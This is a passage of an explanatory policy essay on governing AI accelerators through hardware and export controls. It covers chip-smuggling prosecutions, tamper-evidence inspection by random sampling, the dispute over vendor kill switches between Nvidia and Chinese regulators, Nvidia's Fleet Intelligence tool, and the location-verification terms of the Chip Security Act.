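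American prosecutors can still charge some of the people involved. A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other firms to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected in cases they report. That could make large smuggling operations riskier, because they need many people, any of whom could report them.

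These measures work on suppliers and middlemen. Once chips are inside China, an American court cannot order anybody to stop using them, and Chinese authorities have no obvious reason to enforce an American control. HDCP's licensing body and Warner Bros. were able to sue LegendSky, a Chinese company, in New York over boxes it was selling to Americans. A firm that unlocked accelerators only for customers in China would be harder to sue in the United States.

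### Evidence of tampering

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a less demanding standard than Rohlf's and explains it by dividing attackers into tiers. Commercial firms trying to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for firmware flaws, which signed firmware and secure boot can address. Well-funded groups without state backing could afford selected physical attacks. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but editing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for them.

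For the first two tiers, the controls only have to make evasion more expensive than compliance. For states, according to the survey, it is enough if an attack leaves evidence that can be found later. The survey's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to inspection.

Random sampling makes inspection practical for large clusters. Suppose a government has tampered with 5,000 of the 10,000 chips at a declared site. An inspector who examines ten at random has a 99.9% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Even if she recognises only half the altered chips she examines, her chance of catching the government is still about 94%. If only 100 chips had been altered, she would have to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one, but 100 chips are of little use for training a large model.

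The survey rates inspection as possible with today's technology but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also need permission to enter, so they would not find smuggled chips at an undeclared site.

Firmware signed with a stolen key can leave the chip's seals intact, so inspectors would have to compare the firmware itself with the approved version. The survey also ranks a back door inserted during design or manufacture as a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips. Such a back door could affect an entire production run. In the cost model, it has a high *F* and a *c* of almost zero.

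Tamper evidence does not replace high attack costs, because the two suit different situations. Inspecting chips for tampering fits an agreement between governments that let each other's inspectors in. Export controls have to work on chips whose owners are hiding them, so Rohlf's concern about the cost per chip matters more there.

### Who would accept a vendor's root key?

In 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had a back door, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules. The regulator also demanded documents, CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported. A reposted news article, *Nvidia warns of disaster*, quotes the regulator's claim that American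 AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The regulator is not known to have published technical evidence for this claim.

Nvidia denied it in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use them. He also cited as a warning the Clipper chip, a failed American plan of the 1990s for encryption hardware that would have given the government access.

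Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since it was trying to sell chips in China. The objection still has some force, because anyone who stole the key to a kill switch could use it against lawful owners. It is weaker against a scheme limited to data-centre accelerators, because such a scheme would not affect a hospital's scanner. A publicly documented control would also differ from a secret back door, though a buyer who distrusts the vendor may not care about the difference.

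A vendor-rooted controller would make part of the regulator's accusation true. Nvidia could decide which controllers its accelerators accept, and Washington could pressure Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after he resigned, and they did. A foreign government might reasonably doubt that Nvidia would refuse an American request to sign something.

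Petrie and colleagues propose spreading the power to approve operating licences among several governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a related requirement that several parties sign before a training run can start, and rates it as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one failed to respond. The survey describes the main objection to remote disablement as political, and notes that the IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors.

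Chinese buyers would probably want the vendor's power to sign firmware divided too, or at least the right to inspect every release before installing it. No chip company is known to have offered this.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia has been more willing to help locate its chips than to disable them. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also planned physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers who failed to comply.

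The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this general kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate's annual defence bill included the Act, but the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported. Congress still had to pass that bill, so the Act was not yet law.

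Cotton's original text would have required location verification on every covered chip before export. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June 2026, is more flexible. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. This could be a location check, periodic on-site audits, or statements from a trusted American company that all the chips are accounted for. Eastland's description of the final version mentions location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that this choice survived.

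A location check works like HDCP 2's seven-millisecond test, except that the clock is in a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. At the speed of a signal in optical fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check relies on the chip's private key staying inside the chip, because someone who extracted the key could use a computer in Malaysia to answer for an accelerator in China.

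The June text does not require component binding. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A controller that the accelerator cannot work without would plainly hinder the accelerator's functionality. The text also exempts chips in the United States, whereas an agreement between governments would presumably have to cover American data centres too.

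Cotton's version told Commerce to study ways of modifying the functions of illicitly acquired chips, which might have led towards binding. The June version omits this. Both versions require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, so it would have to work out something like *F* and *c* for real chips.
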